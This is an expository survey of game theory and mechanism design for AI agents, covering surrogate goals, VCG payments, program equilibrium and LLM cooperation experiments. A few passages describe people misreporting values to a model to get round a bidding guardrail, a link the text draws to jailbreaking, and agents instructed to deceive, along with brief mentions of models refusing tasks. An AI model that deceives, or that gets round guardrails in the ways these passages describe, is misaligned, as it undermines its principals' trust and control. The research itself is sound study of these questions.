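The researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario and compared how often a model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary threat. End-to-end fine-tuning, which they tried only on GPT-3.5, produced the closest match. The three-step procedure was almost as good, and the single prompt was much worse.

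They also checked whether models had started to care about burning money in general. In 1,216 scenarios without threats, a model could choose whether to stop money from burning. The three-step procedure changed the probability that it did so by roughly 1–5 percentage points, and fine-tuning by about 9. The single prompt changed it by a little over 5 points when models reasoned first and by more than 10 when they didn't.

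The models also handled threats poorly in early tests. Some never gave in, which would have made the experiment trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to add detailed instructions about which threats to take seriously. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step procedure produced usable results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. With the single prompt, Claude 3 Opus did much worse on tests of general ability, apparently because it refused more questions.

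These models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may follow a simple prompt more reliably. A harder problem is that the agents could only give in or refuse. A real business might answer hostile advertisements with advertisements of its own, and it isn't clear what response to burning money would be equivalent. The experiments also had no live threatener, so they don't show whether anyone would choose to threaten the surrogate goal.

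### The temptation to cheat

A threatener will target the surrogate goal only if it believes that the agent really cares about it. The desert example shows why it might doubt this. Without armies, a clash is worth 1 to each country. A representative who knew this would always demand the desert, getting 1 instead of 0 if the other side also demands it, and 2 instead of 1 if it doesn't. Each country would therefore gain by secretly telling its representative the truth. If the other country suspected this, it might go back to sending an army.

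The countries therefore need to make their instructions binding and visible, and each country's instructions need to depend on the other's. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that others can verify afterwards, and shows that in some settings it is computationally hard even to determine whether a safe improvement exists.

Private information is another obstacle. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides may not know whether a threat against the surrogate goal is more or less attractive than one against the original goal, or by how much. A principal could therefore set the agent's concern for the surrogate goal too low to attract threats, or so high that it invites more of them.

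A principal can also cheat before the agent starts work. It has less reason to build a moderate agent if conflict will be harmless. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects others to adopt a safe improvement only if doing so doesn't lead to higher demands, but it is unsure how to define this condition. For example, an agent that demands 60% of a resource whether or not the other side adopts the improvement seems to meet the condition, but it might have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that the other side would refuse.

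A credible safe improvement is better for a principal than its original instructions, but it may not be the principal's best option. A principal that can make binding commitments could instead commit its agent to the outcome the principal likes best. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that others may resist such a commitment out of a sense of fairness or to protect their reputation, but have no reason to resist a change that helps them. This is plausible when both sides will deal with each other again, but it requires assumptions about the other side's character that the theory was supposed to avoid.

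### Disagreement over which improvement to adopt

A game can have several safe improvements that favour different principals. Suppose the countries could also agree that, if both leaders demand the desert, the first country gets it peacefully. The first country would prefer this to the original proposal, and the second would prefer the original. The countries no longer have to agree about the desert itself, but they still have to agree on which proposal to use to avoid fighting over it.

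Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that this difficulty "cannot be denied". They suggest that a principal can accept whichever safe improvement the other side demands, provided no further safe improvement is possible. In the desert example, even the less favourable proposal removes the risk of war. But if the other side expects this flexibility, it will demand the safe improvement it likes best. If both sides are flexible, they still need a way to choose, such as picking the symmetric option in a symmetric game.

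This second dispute is less dangerous than the first if the agents return to their original instructions when they can't agree, because the principals then lose only the improvement.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a more formal solution called renegotiation. Each agent bargains as it originally would have, but if the result is conflict, it proposes less destructive outcomes and accepts one that the other has also proposed. For instance, two sides might agree to honour the result of a simulated war. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the paper gives conditions under which every agent would choose to take part and none would end up worse off than if it had conceded everything. The conditions include committing at the same time and being able to verify what the others would have done in other circumstances.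 Today's agents don't meet the second condition, because their prompts are private and their outputs are unpredictable.

### Alignment with a principal and cooperation between agents

Principals can do badly because their agents don't serve them, or because the agents serve them well but cooperate badly with each other. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates these problems. A delegation game has two sets of payoffs for the same actions, one for the agents and one for their principals.

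In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, worth 6, and a road along the beach, worth 2. Congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 if both choose the motorway and by 2 if both choose the beach road. The motorway is dominant, meaning each car does better on it whatever the other chooses, so both take it and get 3. If they took different roads, the average would be 4. If the passengers have the same preferences as their cars, each car is aligned with its passengers, but the cars still fail to cooperate.

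Suppose the second passenger actually likes the beach road as much as the first likes the motorway. With both cars on the motorway, the second passenger gets 2 − 3 = −1. Correcting the second car's goal to match this preference would send it to the beach road, which would remove the congestion and give each passenger 6.

Sourbut and colleagues measure four things on scales from 0 to 1. Individual alignment is how similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's, and individual capability is how close the agent comes to a best response. Collective alignment is how similar the agents' preferences are to each other. Collective capability, C, is how far the agents get from their worst equilibrium towards the highest average payoff. When agents and principals use matching utility scales, the principals' average loss compared with their best possible result is at most

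M + (w₀ − w_e) + (1 − C)(w* − w₀).

Here M is a penalty for misalignment between agents and principals, w* is the agents' highest possible average payoff, w₀ is their average in the worst Nash equilibrium, and w_e is the lowest average that their individual mistakes could produce. For two perfectly aligned cars that make no mistakes, M is 0, w₀ and w_e are both 3, and w* is 4. The loss is therefore at most 1 − C, and it is 1 if the cars don't cooperate at all.

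In simulations of small random games, the principals' average payoff rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordination is easy when there are only about ten outcomes. Alignment was also easier to estimate from data. To judge capability, an observer needs to know what the agents could have achieved, and agents that always play the same way may never reveal it.

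Sourbut and colleagues do not study how principals respond to each other's choice of agent. When principals do respond to each other, a principal may not want a perfectly aligned agent. In the quantity game, the agent with a bonus of 15 is misaligned, yet it raises its own principal's profit from 400 to 450. The principals' combined profit falls from 800 to 675, so the misalignment still harms them as a group. In the price game, both principals gain from misaligned agents while customers lose, but a delegation game between the two firms does not include customers.

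## Designing rules when agents can misreport their preferences

Principals can choose their own agents' goals, but a platform that hosts agents from many principals can't, and it usually can't see what the agents want either. If it asks them, self-interested agents will give whatever answers serve them best.

Suppose a platform must choose between two upgrades to a service that three agents share. The table shows how many dollars each upgrade is worth to each agent.

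| | Upgrade A | Upgrade B |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 30 | 0 |
| Second agent | 0 | 20 |
| Third agent | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 30 | 35 |

B has the higher total. But if the platform asks for values and picks the higher total, the first agent can get A by claiming it is worth $1,000. The others can exaggerate in return, and then the platform learns nothing from the reports.

Mechanism design is the branch of game theory that looks for rules that lead to a good outcome even when self-interested agents can misreport their preferences. A mechanism specifies what each agent may do or report, and which outcome and payments follow. In a direct mechanism, agents only report their preferences. A direct mechanism is incentive compatible if honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium. It is strategy-proof if honesty is each agent's best choice whatever the others report, so agents don't need to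 predict each other's reports.

### The revelation principle

A designer can consider only honest direct mechanisms without losing any outcome that other rules could achieve. If an agent with preferences θ has a dominant strategy s(θ) under some rules, the designer can instead ask each agent for θ, work out s(θ), and apply the original rules to those strategies. An agent that gained by reporting θ′ would also have gained under the original rules by playing s(θ′) instead of s(θ), which is impossible because s(θ) is dominant. The same argument works for Nash equilibria.

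For example, suppose two bidders compete in an auction where the winner pays its own bid, and each bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. In equilibrium, each bids half its value. The auctioneer could instead ask for their values and charge the winner half of what it reports. Honesty is then an equilibrium, because the auctioneer halves the reported values just as the bidders would have halved their bids.

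This result, the revelation principle, is most useful for proving that no mechanism can achieve a given outcome, since it is enough to rule out honest direct mechanisms. Shoham and Leyton-Brown warn against applying it too literally, because the designer has to do the agents' calculations, the agents have to disclose everything, and the new mechanism may have extra equilibria in which agents lie.

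### Paying for the harm to others

The best-known strategy-proof mechanism is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule. The designer picks the option with the highest total reported value, and each agent pays the amount by which its presence lowers the others' total value.

| | Others' total without this agent | Others' total with this agent | Payment | Value minus payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
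| Second agent | 30 | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| Third agent | 30 | 20 | 10 | 5 |

Without the second agent, A would win by 30 to 15 and the other agents would get 30. If it takes part, B wins and the others get 15, so the second agent pays the difference of 15.

To see why honesty is dominant, write v(x) for an agent's true value for option x, R(x) for the total that the others report for x, and H for the total that the others would have got without this agent. If the designer picks x, the agent's payoff is

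v(x) + R(x) − H.

The agent's report cannot affect H, so the agent wants the designer to pick the option that maximises v(x) + R(x). The designer picks that option if the agent reports v honestly.

In the example, the second agent can have B for $15 or go without it. If it reported 10, it would lose an option worth $20, and if it reported 100, nothing would change. The first agent could get A by reporting more than 35, but would then pay $35 for something worth $30. The payments give each agent a stake in the others' payoffs, as a concern weight of 1 would, but the agents can remain selfish.

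When only one item is for sale, this method is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Both versions assume that an agent's payoff is its value minus its payment, so paying a dollar lowers every agent's payoff by the same amount.

### Collusion and leftover money

No agent can gain by lying alone, but the second and third agents can gain by lying together. If both report that B is worth $35, B wins even if either report is removed, so neither agent pays anything. They don't need a contract to enforce this, because once one has reported $35, the other cannot gain by changing its own report. But they need to know roughly what A is worth to the first agent. If A were worth $60, B would still win by $70 to $60, but each of them would pay $25, more than B is worth to either.

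One agent can do the same under two names. If an agent valued B at $35 and faced only the first agent, it would win and pay $30. If it registered twice and reported $35 each time, it would pay nothing. This is a serious weakness on platforms where anyone can open another account.

A platform that wants honest reports also cannot simply return the money agents pay, because an agent could then gain by misreporting. If all three agents reported honestly and the platform shared the $25 equally, each would receive $8.33. But if the first agent reported 34 instead of 30, B would still win, the other two would pay $33 between them, and the first agent's share would rise to $11.

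A better-designed rule cannot remove all these problems. Shoham and Leyton-Brown prove that, when agents can have any values for the options, every strategy-proof mechanism that always picks the option with the highest total value must use payments of this general form. Designers can change only the part of each agent's payment that does not depend on that agent's own report.

### What no rules can achieve

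Without payments, the designer has far fewer rules to choose from. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed independently in the 1970s that if at least three options can win and agents may rank them in any order, the only strategy-proof rules are dictatorial, meaning that one fixed agent always gets its favourite.

The proof starts from a property of every strategy-proof rule: if x wins and one voter then changes their ranking without moving any option from below x to above it, x must still win. Suppose y won instead. The voter must originally have ranked y below x, since otherwise they could have gained by submitting the second ranking from the start. They still rank y below x, so they could now gain by submitting the first ranking, which a strategy-proof rule does not allow.

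Suppose every voter ranks a first and b last. Option a wins, because it wins for some set of rankings and moving it up cannot make it lose. Suppose the voters then move b to the top of their rankings one at a time. At some voter, the winner changes from a to b. When there is a third option, repeated use of the same property shows that a wins whenever this voter ranks it first, even if everyone else ranks it last. Every option has such a voter, and it must be the same voter for all of them, because otherwise two of these voters could rank different options first and both options would have to win.

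The theorem does not apply when there are only two options, where majority voting is strategy-proof, or when preferences have a suitable structure. Suppose three people share an office, their ideal temperatures are 18, 21 and 23 degrees, and each prefers temperatures closer to their ideal. Setting the thermostat to the median request, 21, is strategy-proof. The person who wants 23 can only change the result by asking for less than 21, which makes the room colder.

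Payments avoid the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem but run into another one. Roger Myerson and Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that a buyer and a seller with private values generally cannot have a mechanism with all of these properties:

- It is incentive compatible.
- They trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does.
- Neither expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody has to subsidise the trade.

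The VCG rule can pay out more money than it collects. In the earlier example, a bicycle is worth $40 to its owner and $60 to a neighbour. The neighbour pays $40, the owner's loss, and the owner receives $60, the neighbour's gain, so someone else must supply the missing $20. According to Shoham and Leyton-Brown, the VCG rule collects at least as much money as any other efficient mechanism that agents would join voluntarily, so the others run a deficit too.

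If both values are equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, the average subsidy is $16.67, equal to the expected gain from trade. The best mechanism without a subsidy achieves 84% of that gain. It allows a trade only when the buyer's value is at least $25 above the seller's, so the bicycle would go unsold. AI agents can negotiate at almost no cost and save people's time, but they cannot remove this loss while each side has a reason to hide its value.

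### Being honest with one's own agent

The revelation principle involves an imagined trusted party who takes honest reports from all participants and then plays well on their behalf. An AI agent does much the same job for one principal, who describes what they want and leaves the agent to bid or negotiate. In *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, Dube (2026) asks when the principal should be honest with the agent.

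When a principal describes their preferences to an agent, they are in effect choosing among the actions that some description would lead the agent to take. The most they can gain by lying is the payoff from the best of these actions minus the payoff from the action an honest description produces. For example, if an agent always bids the value its principal reports, the principal gains nothing by lying in a second-price auction. But if the winner pays its own bid, an honest principal never makes a profit and should report a lower value.

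Dube applies this to guardrails, such as a limit on how much an agent may bid. Let a* be the reachable action that is best for the principal when there is no guardrail, and suppose no other is equally good. A guardrail can have three properties:

- It is binding if an honest description no longer leads to a*.
- It is truthful if no false description gives the principal a higher expected payoff than an honest one.
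- It is capability-preserving if some description still leads to a*.

The "trilemma of aligned delegation" is that no guardrail can be truthful, capability-preserving and binding all at once. If a guardrail preserves capability, the agent can still reach a*, which is still better for it than any other reachable action. If the guardrail is also truthful, no description gets the agent a better result than an honest one. An honest description must therefore lead to a*, so the guardrail is not binding.

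In one of Dube's examples, the best bid is half the principal's value, but a guardrail limits bids to 40% of the reported value. A principal with a value of $100 gets a bid of $40 instead of $50, but can restore the $50 bid by reporting a value of $125.

The proof follows almost directly from the definitions. A guardrail that changes nothing still counts as binding if the agent was already choosing badly, so the theorem covers any agent that does less for its principal than it could. The theorem is useful for comparing designs. If a filter alters the action the agent chose, a principal may still be able to get the best action by lying. If the agent knows its limits and picks the best permitted action, the principal has no reason to lie, but the guardrail may leave the principal worse off. That loss can be intentional when the guardrail protects outsiders, since a principal who wants help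 with fraud should not get it however they describe the request.

Dube tested 25 language models as bidders against one rival whose bid was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 300. The winner paid its own bid, so the best bid was half the client's value. A filter unknown to the models counted only 40% of any amount above 40. If the client's value was 200 and the model bid 100, the filter reduced the bid to 64. The client could restore it to 100 by reporting a value of 380, so that the model bid 190. Clients of all 25 models could gain by exaggerating, on average by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8 depending on the model.

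When Dube instead let five of the models choose from a menu of permitted bids, four chose the best one after an honest report. Telling the same five the filter's formula worked less well because three miscalculated how to adjust. Limiting every bid to 40 also made honesty optimal for all 25 models, but it left their clients much worse off. Dube suggests that the same incentive explains why people try to "jailbreak" models by disguising their requests. The experiment does not test this, because Dube imposed the limits and did not study the models' own safety training.

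A guardrail that preserves each agent's best action can still harm the group. In the Stag Hunt, hunting hare is the best response to a partner who is equally likely to hunt either animal. A guardrail that changes every "stag" to "hare" keeps that action available, but it removes the equilibrium in which both agents hunt stag. The highest equilibrium total then falls from 8 (4 each) to 6 (3 each).

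### Auctions for what a model writes

Agents can also compete over the text that a language model produces. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) presents the first auction for such text. Each advertiser submits a bid and a language model that writes the way the advertiser would like. The auction then produces a joint advertisement one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the paper's example, a resort and an airline share an advertisement for a holiday in Hawaii.

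The simplest version weights each model's probabilities by its advertiser's bid. Suppose the resort's model assigns probability 0.8 to "beach" as the next word, and the airline's model assigns it 0.2. If the resort bids 3 and the airline bids 1, the combined probability is (3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2)/4 = 0.65.

Payments are based on the second-price auction. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "beach" if the number is below 0.65. Otherwise, it writes another word and the resort pays nothing. If the number is 0.1, the resort also pays nothing, because "beach" would have appeared even if the resort had bid zero. If the number is 0.5, the resort pays 1, the lowest bid that would have produced "beach".

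Dütting and colleagues assume that advertisers submit their models honestly, because they doubt that anyone could manipulate word probabilities well enough to improve a whole text. The assumption matters because a dishonest model can still shift the probability of a single word. Suppose a resort and another advertiser each bid 1, and their honest models together give "beach" a probability of 0.5. If the resort instead submitted a model that always wrote "beach", the probability would rise to 0.6, closer to the 0.8 it wants, though the resort would also pay somewhat more.

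Later designs put advertisements into answers people have asked for, so the designer must also protect the reader. Han and Dai (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, treat the ad-free text as a competitor and set each advertiser a minimum bid that falls as the ad's relevance rises. If the ad-free text sets a standard of 0.3, an ad with a relevance of 0.1 needs a value of at least $3 per click, and one with a relevance of 0.3 needs only $1. Honest bidding is a dominant strategy if the chance of a click is proportional to relevance.

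Payments that encourage honest bidding can take a lot of computation to calculate. *LLM-Auction* (2025) therefore charges winners their own bids, even though advertisers who maximise profit will then bid less than their true values. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) keeps honest bidding a dominant strategy by selling something easier to measure, the number of a model's internal units that the platform adjusts in a brand's favour. So far this works only for single replies, not for longer conversations.

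### Voting on how a model behaves

Developers also combine preferences in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on many people's comparisons of its answers. The raters usually cannot buy influence, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses the theorem to show that with k raters, any strategy-proof method will sometimes achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible welfare.

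Giving up on honesty can also lead to bad outcomes. With one existing method, a single dishonest rater can, in the worst case, make the trained model almost useless to the group by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose estimating how much each rater values each feature and using the median, as with the office thermostat. This is approximately strategy-proof if the model can vary every feature independently, which real models may not be able to do.

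Raters can manipulate ordinary RLHF partly because they can misreport how strongly they prefer an answer, by changing how often they choose it over another. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that if raters can misreport only which answer they prefer, not how strongly, RLHF approaches a strategy-proof rule that amounts to a separate vote on each issue.

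### When there is no single true report

All these guarantees require an agent to have definite preferences to report, but a language model's preference judgements can depend on the question's wording. Suppose the second agent in the VCG example values B at $20 when asked one way and at $14 when asked another. With the first answer, B wins and the agent pays $15, while with the second, A wins by $30 to $29. Both answers are sincere, so strategy-proofness doesn't determine which one the agent should give, and whoever writes the question can decide the result.

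An agent with incomplete preferences may have only a range of values for B, say $10 to $25. Under the VCG rule, reporting less than $10 risks losing B when its price is below every value in the range, and reporting more than $25 risks paying more than any of those values. Within the range, no report is clearly better than another. Any report in the range therefore counts as honest, and two honest reports can lead to different outcomes.

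An agent with cyclic preferences has no honest ranking to submit at all, because any ranking misstates at least one of them.

Dütting and colleagues assume very little about preferences, because a language model supplies probabilities for the next token but not a value for every possible set of probabilities. If an advertiser's ideal probabilities for two words are 0.6 and 0.4, they assume it prefers 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.8 and 0.2, which is further off in the same direction. They don't assume anything about whether it prefers 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.2, which are off in opposite directions.

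Designers can still require that a higher bid never gives an advertiser a mix of word probabilities it clearly likes less. Averaging the advertisers' preferred probabilities, weighted by their bids, meets this requirement, but averaging the logarithms of those probabilities does not. Suppose both advertisers want a certain word to appear half the time and disagree only about two others. With equal bids, the logarithmic method can raise the shared word's probability to 5/9, which neither wants. An advertiser that raised its bid from zero to match the other's would therefore move that probability away from its own ideal. The requirement is weaker than strategy-proofness because it does not identify one correct bid, but designers can apply it without knowing an advertiser's complete utility function.

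### Whether agents notice that honesty pays

A strategy-proof rule works as intended only if agents recognise that honesty is their best choice, and people often don't. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024) reviews the evidence. The programme that matches American medical graduates to jobs is strategy-proof for practical purposes and tells applicants to rank jobs honestly, yet 17% of those surveyed said they had not. In a 1987 laboratory experiment, second-price auctions produced the predicted price at most 20% of the time. Ascending auctions, where the price rises until one bidder is left, produced it 76% of the time, although the two formats are equivalent in theory.

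Li's explanation is that an ascending auction requires less reasoning. Suppose an item is worth $40 to you and the price has reached $30. Quitting now gets you nothing, so staying until the price reaches $40 can't leave you worse off. In a sealed second-price auction, bidding $40 might win you nothing and bidding $50 might win you a bargain. To see that $50 is still a mistake, you have to compare the two bids for each possible rival bid.

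A rule is obviously strategy-proof if, at any point where an agent could first depart from honesty, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing. In 2017 the US government used such a rule to buy back broadcasting rights from television stations. The government made each station a series of falling offers, and the station could quit at any time and keep its rights. The calculations behind the offers were too complex for most stations to check, but a station didn't need to understand them to see that it should stay until the offer fell below what its rights were worth.

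Rules that are obviously strategy-proof also resist some collusion. If every member of a group could gain by lying together, then for the first member to depart from honesty, some possible result of lying would be better than some possible result of staying honest. Honesty would therefore not be obviously best for that member. The VCG rule in the three-agent example is not obviously strategy-proof, because the second and third agents can both gain by lying together. Bribes remain possible even in an ascending auction, since a bidder can pay a rival to quit early.

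In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested whether simpler rules also help language models. Three copies of a model bid for an item that was worth between $0 and $49 to each copy. The table shows how far bids were from true values on average, with negative numbers for bids that were too low.

| Model | Sealed second-price auction | Ascending auction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
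| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

In their written plans, the models often said they would bid just below their value to keep a profit margin. That makes sense when winners pay their own bids, but not when they pay the second-highest bid. Reminding the models that a bid determines whether they win, not what they pay, cut the average size of the error from $3.20 to $1.95. Asking them to think about their opponents' bids increased it from $3.16 to $3.93.

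Rising prices may help partly for reasons other than obvious strategy-proofness. In an experiment with people, Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2022) displayed a rising clock but kept the strategic structure of the sealed auction, which is not obviously strategy-proof. According to *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026), this change alone removed about half of the gap in errors between the sealed auction and an ascending auction in which bidders saw their rivals leave. The clock may help by making bidders ask whether a slightly higher price would still be worth paying. If so, designers can get part of the benefit by changing how they present a rule, which is useful because no obviously strategy-proof rule exists for many goals.

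The models in Zhu and colleagues' main test are old, and more capable models already bid close to their true values. In Dube's experiment, 17 of the 25 models chose the best bid every time in an auction where the winner paid its own bid, and all five models tested in a second-price auction bid the value they were given. Bidding mistakes are therefore becoming a weaker objection to mechanism design for AI bidders, at least when the rules are this simple. But these agents still bid on behalf of people, who may not realise when it is in their interest to be honest with their own agents.

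## Mediators, contracts and other binding commitments

An auctioneer can impose rules because bidders have to go through the auction. Agents can also agree to rules that bind them. In the TCP game, a binding commitment can remove the temptation to install the defective version (D) instead of the correct one (C), even though each user still cares only about their own delay.

Suppose a trusted service offers to install the software for anyone who asks, and publishes its rule in advance. If both users delegate the choice, it installs C for both. If only one delegates, it installs D for that user. Game theorists call such a service a mediator. The table shows one user's payoff.

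| | Colleague delegates | Colleague: C | Colleague: D |
|---|---|---|---|
| **User delegates** | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| **User: C** | −4 | −1 | −4 |
| **User: D** | −3 | 0 | −3 |

Delegating is never worse than choosing D, and it is better when the colleague delegates too. Both users delegating is therefore an equilibrium, which cuts each user's delay from 3 milliseconds to 1. But both choosing D is still an equilibrium, because a user who delegates alone gains nothing.

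The users could instead sign a contract under which a user who installs D while the other installs C must pay the other t cents. Suppose each millisecond of delay costs a user one cent.

| | Colleague: C | Colleague: D |
|---|---|---|
| **User: C** | −1 | −4 + t |
| **User: D** | −t | −3 |

C is better by t − 1 in both columns, so it is strictly dominant when t is more than 1. Both users then install C and nobody pays anything, so both gain by signing.

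### Programs that read each other

Agents may not need a mediator if they can read each other's code. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before it acts. In a program equilibrium, no player could gain by submitting a different program.

Tennenholtz's main example is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. In the TCP game, two copies get −1 each. A user who submits any other program faces D and gets at most −3, so neither user gains by switching. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes that three earlier authors, starting with McAfee in 1984, had described the same program. Tennenholtz extended the idea to other games and proved a version of the folk theorem that doesn't require the game to be repeated.

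This equilibrium is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one agent's program is written in C++ and the other's in Python, the agents will defect against each other. Even an extra space would have the same effect. Two companies that write their agents separately would therefore almost never cooperate in this way.

One repair is to have each program check what the other will do rather than how its code is written. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Other programs cannot exploit FairBot if its logic proves only true statements.

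Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's decision depends on the other's. Let P be the statement that both cooperate. If a proof of P exists, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The programs' logic can carry out this argument, so it can prove "if P is provable, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove this can also prove P. Both programs therefore find a proof of P and cooperate.

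Real programs cannot search through proofs of every length, but the 2016 paper shows that cooperation still works if the search limit is high enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, November 2026) gives a computer-checked version of the theory for programs with such limits.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a simpler fix. The program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain eventually reaches a program that cooperates outright, so all the others cooperate too. If ε is 5%, the chain contains 20 programs on average. A TCP user whose program always defected against this one would wait 2.85 milliseconds on average instead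 of 1.

With three players, each program has to simulate two others, so the number of simulations can grow without limit. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) solves this with a more general program. It also shows that simulation can't achieve every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem unless the programs share a source of random numbers.

According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), the best programs in a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament ignored their opponents' code because analysing it was so unreliable.

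Language models are much better at reading code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, answered correctly about 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

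Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had Kimi K2 agents write programs for two games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid. The agents revised their programs over ten rounds, after seeing the opponent's previous program. Some agents were told simply to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive when it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. When they simulated a population in which higher-earning types spread, both honest and deceptive populations could be stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the coin game, plain payoff maximisers took over.

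These results only partly test program equilibrium. The agents' programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards, when the agents learned from earlier results instead. Much of the cooperation may therefore have come from playing repeatedly.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* has players publish their strategies in ordinary prose instead of code, and a language model interprets them. The paper reports that the same reasoning leads to defection against an unknown opponent and to conditional cooperation when the opponent's policy is readable.

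### Comparing the mechanisms

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts using the same models and games. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own total points, and tested every combination of models three times in four social dilemmas:

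- The Prisoner's Dilemma.
- A public goods game with three players and a multiplier of 1.5.
- A trust game, in which an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a business and the owner decides whether to share the returns.
- The Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both sellers get that amount. If not, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus $2 and the other gets the lower price minus $2. Each wants to undercut the other slightly, which drives both down to $2.

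With repetition, the same players met again with 80% probability after each round and saw the last three rounds. With reputation, partners changed every round. One version showed a partner's recent games, and a fuller version also showed the records of that partner's past opponents. For mediators and contracts, every model proposed a design and the models voted on which to use. Each model could then choose whether to delegate to the mediator or accept the contract.

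The table shows average payoffs on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The last column shows the average after a simulation in which models that earned more became more common. The researchers could not run this simulation for reputation.

| Mechanism | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, simple form | 0.32 | – |
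| Reputation, fuller form | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. When models cooperated under the mechanisms, they mostly explained their choices in terms of their own payoffs and equilibrium play. This suggests that the mechanisms changed which actions had the highest payoffs without changing the models' goals.

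Without a mediator or contract, selection removed the models that sometimes cooperated, but with one, it removed the models that used the mechanism badly. GPT-4o, for example, averaged 0.24 with a mediator, while both versions of Gemini averaged over 0.85. The final scores near 1 therefore come from populations made up mostly of models that use the mechanism well.

### Why equal theoretical power gave unequal results

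Tewolde and colleagues prove that, in theory, all these mechanisms except the simple form of reputation can support cooperation equally well. If every player in a game prefers the combination of actions a to a Nash equilibrium s*, each of these mechanisms has a subgame perfect equilibrium in which the players get the payoffs from a. For repetition and reputation, this also requires that another round is likely enough. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, the players' strategies remain best responses after any history, so nobody relies on a threat they would not want to carry out.

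The proofs all use the same idea, which is to play a as long as everyone does their part and return to s* otherwise:

- With repetition, players return to s* forever after anyone departs from a.
- With reputation, they play s* against anyone in bad standing.
- A mediator plays a if everyone delegates, and otherwise plays s* for those who did.
- A contract entitles each player who does their part in a to collect a sum M from every other player. If M is larger than anyone could gain by departing from a, doing one's part is dominant. If everyone does so, the payments cancel out.

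But the theorem shows only that a good equilibrium exists. Everyone defecting and rejecting any contract is still an equilibrium too, so agents can still fail to coordinate, as in the Stag Hunt. The proof for reputation also requires full histories. With only three rounds of history, as in the experiments, the paper proves a weaker result that allows empty threats.

Repetition and reputation also require every model to work out a good strategy and follow it, whereas one good proposal for a mediator or contract can be enough for the whole group. In most cases, all the models approved at least one proposal 70–90% of the time. They accepted winning contracts even more often, and choosing an action was then easy. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, which helps explain why mediators did worse than contracts.

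The gap between mediators and contracts comes almost entirely from the public goods game.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Trust game | Traveler's Dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 |

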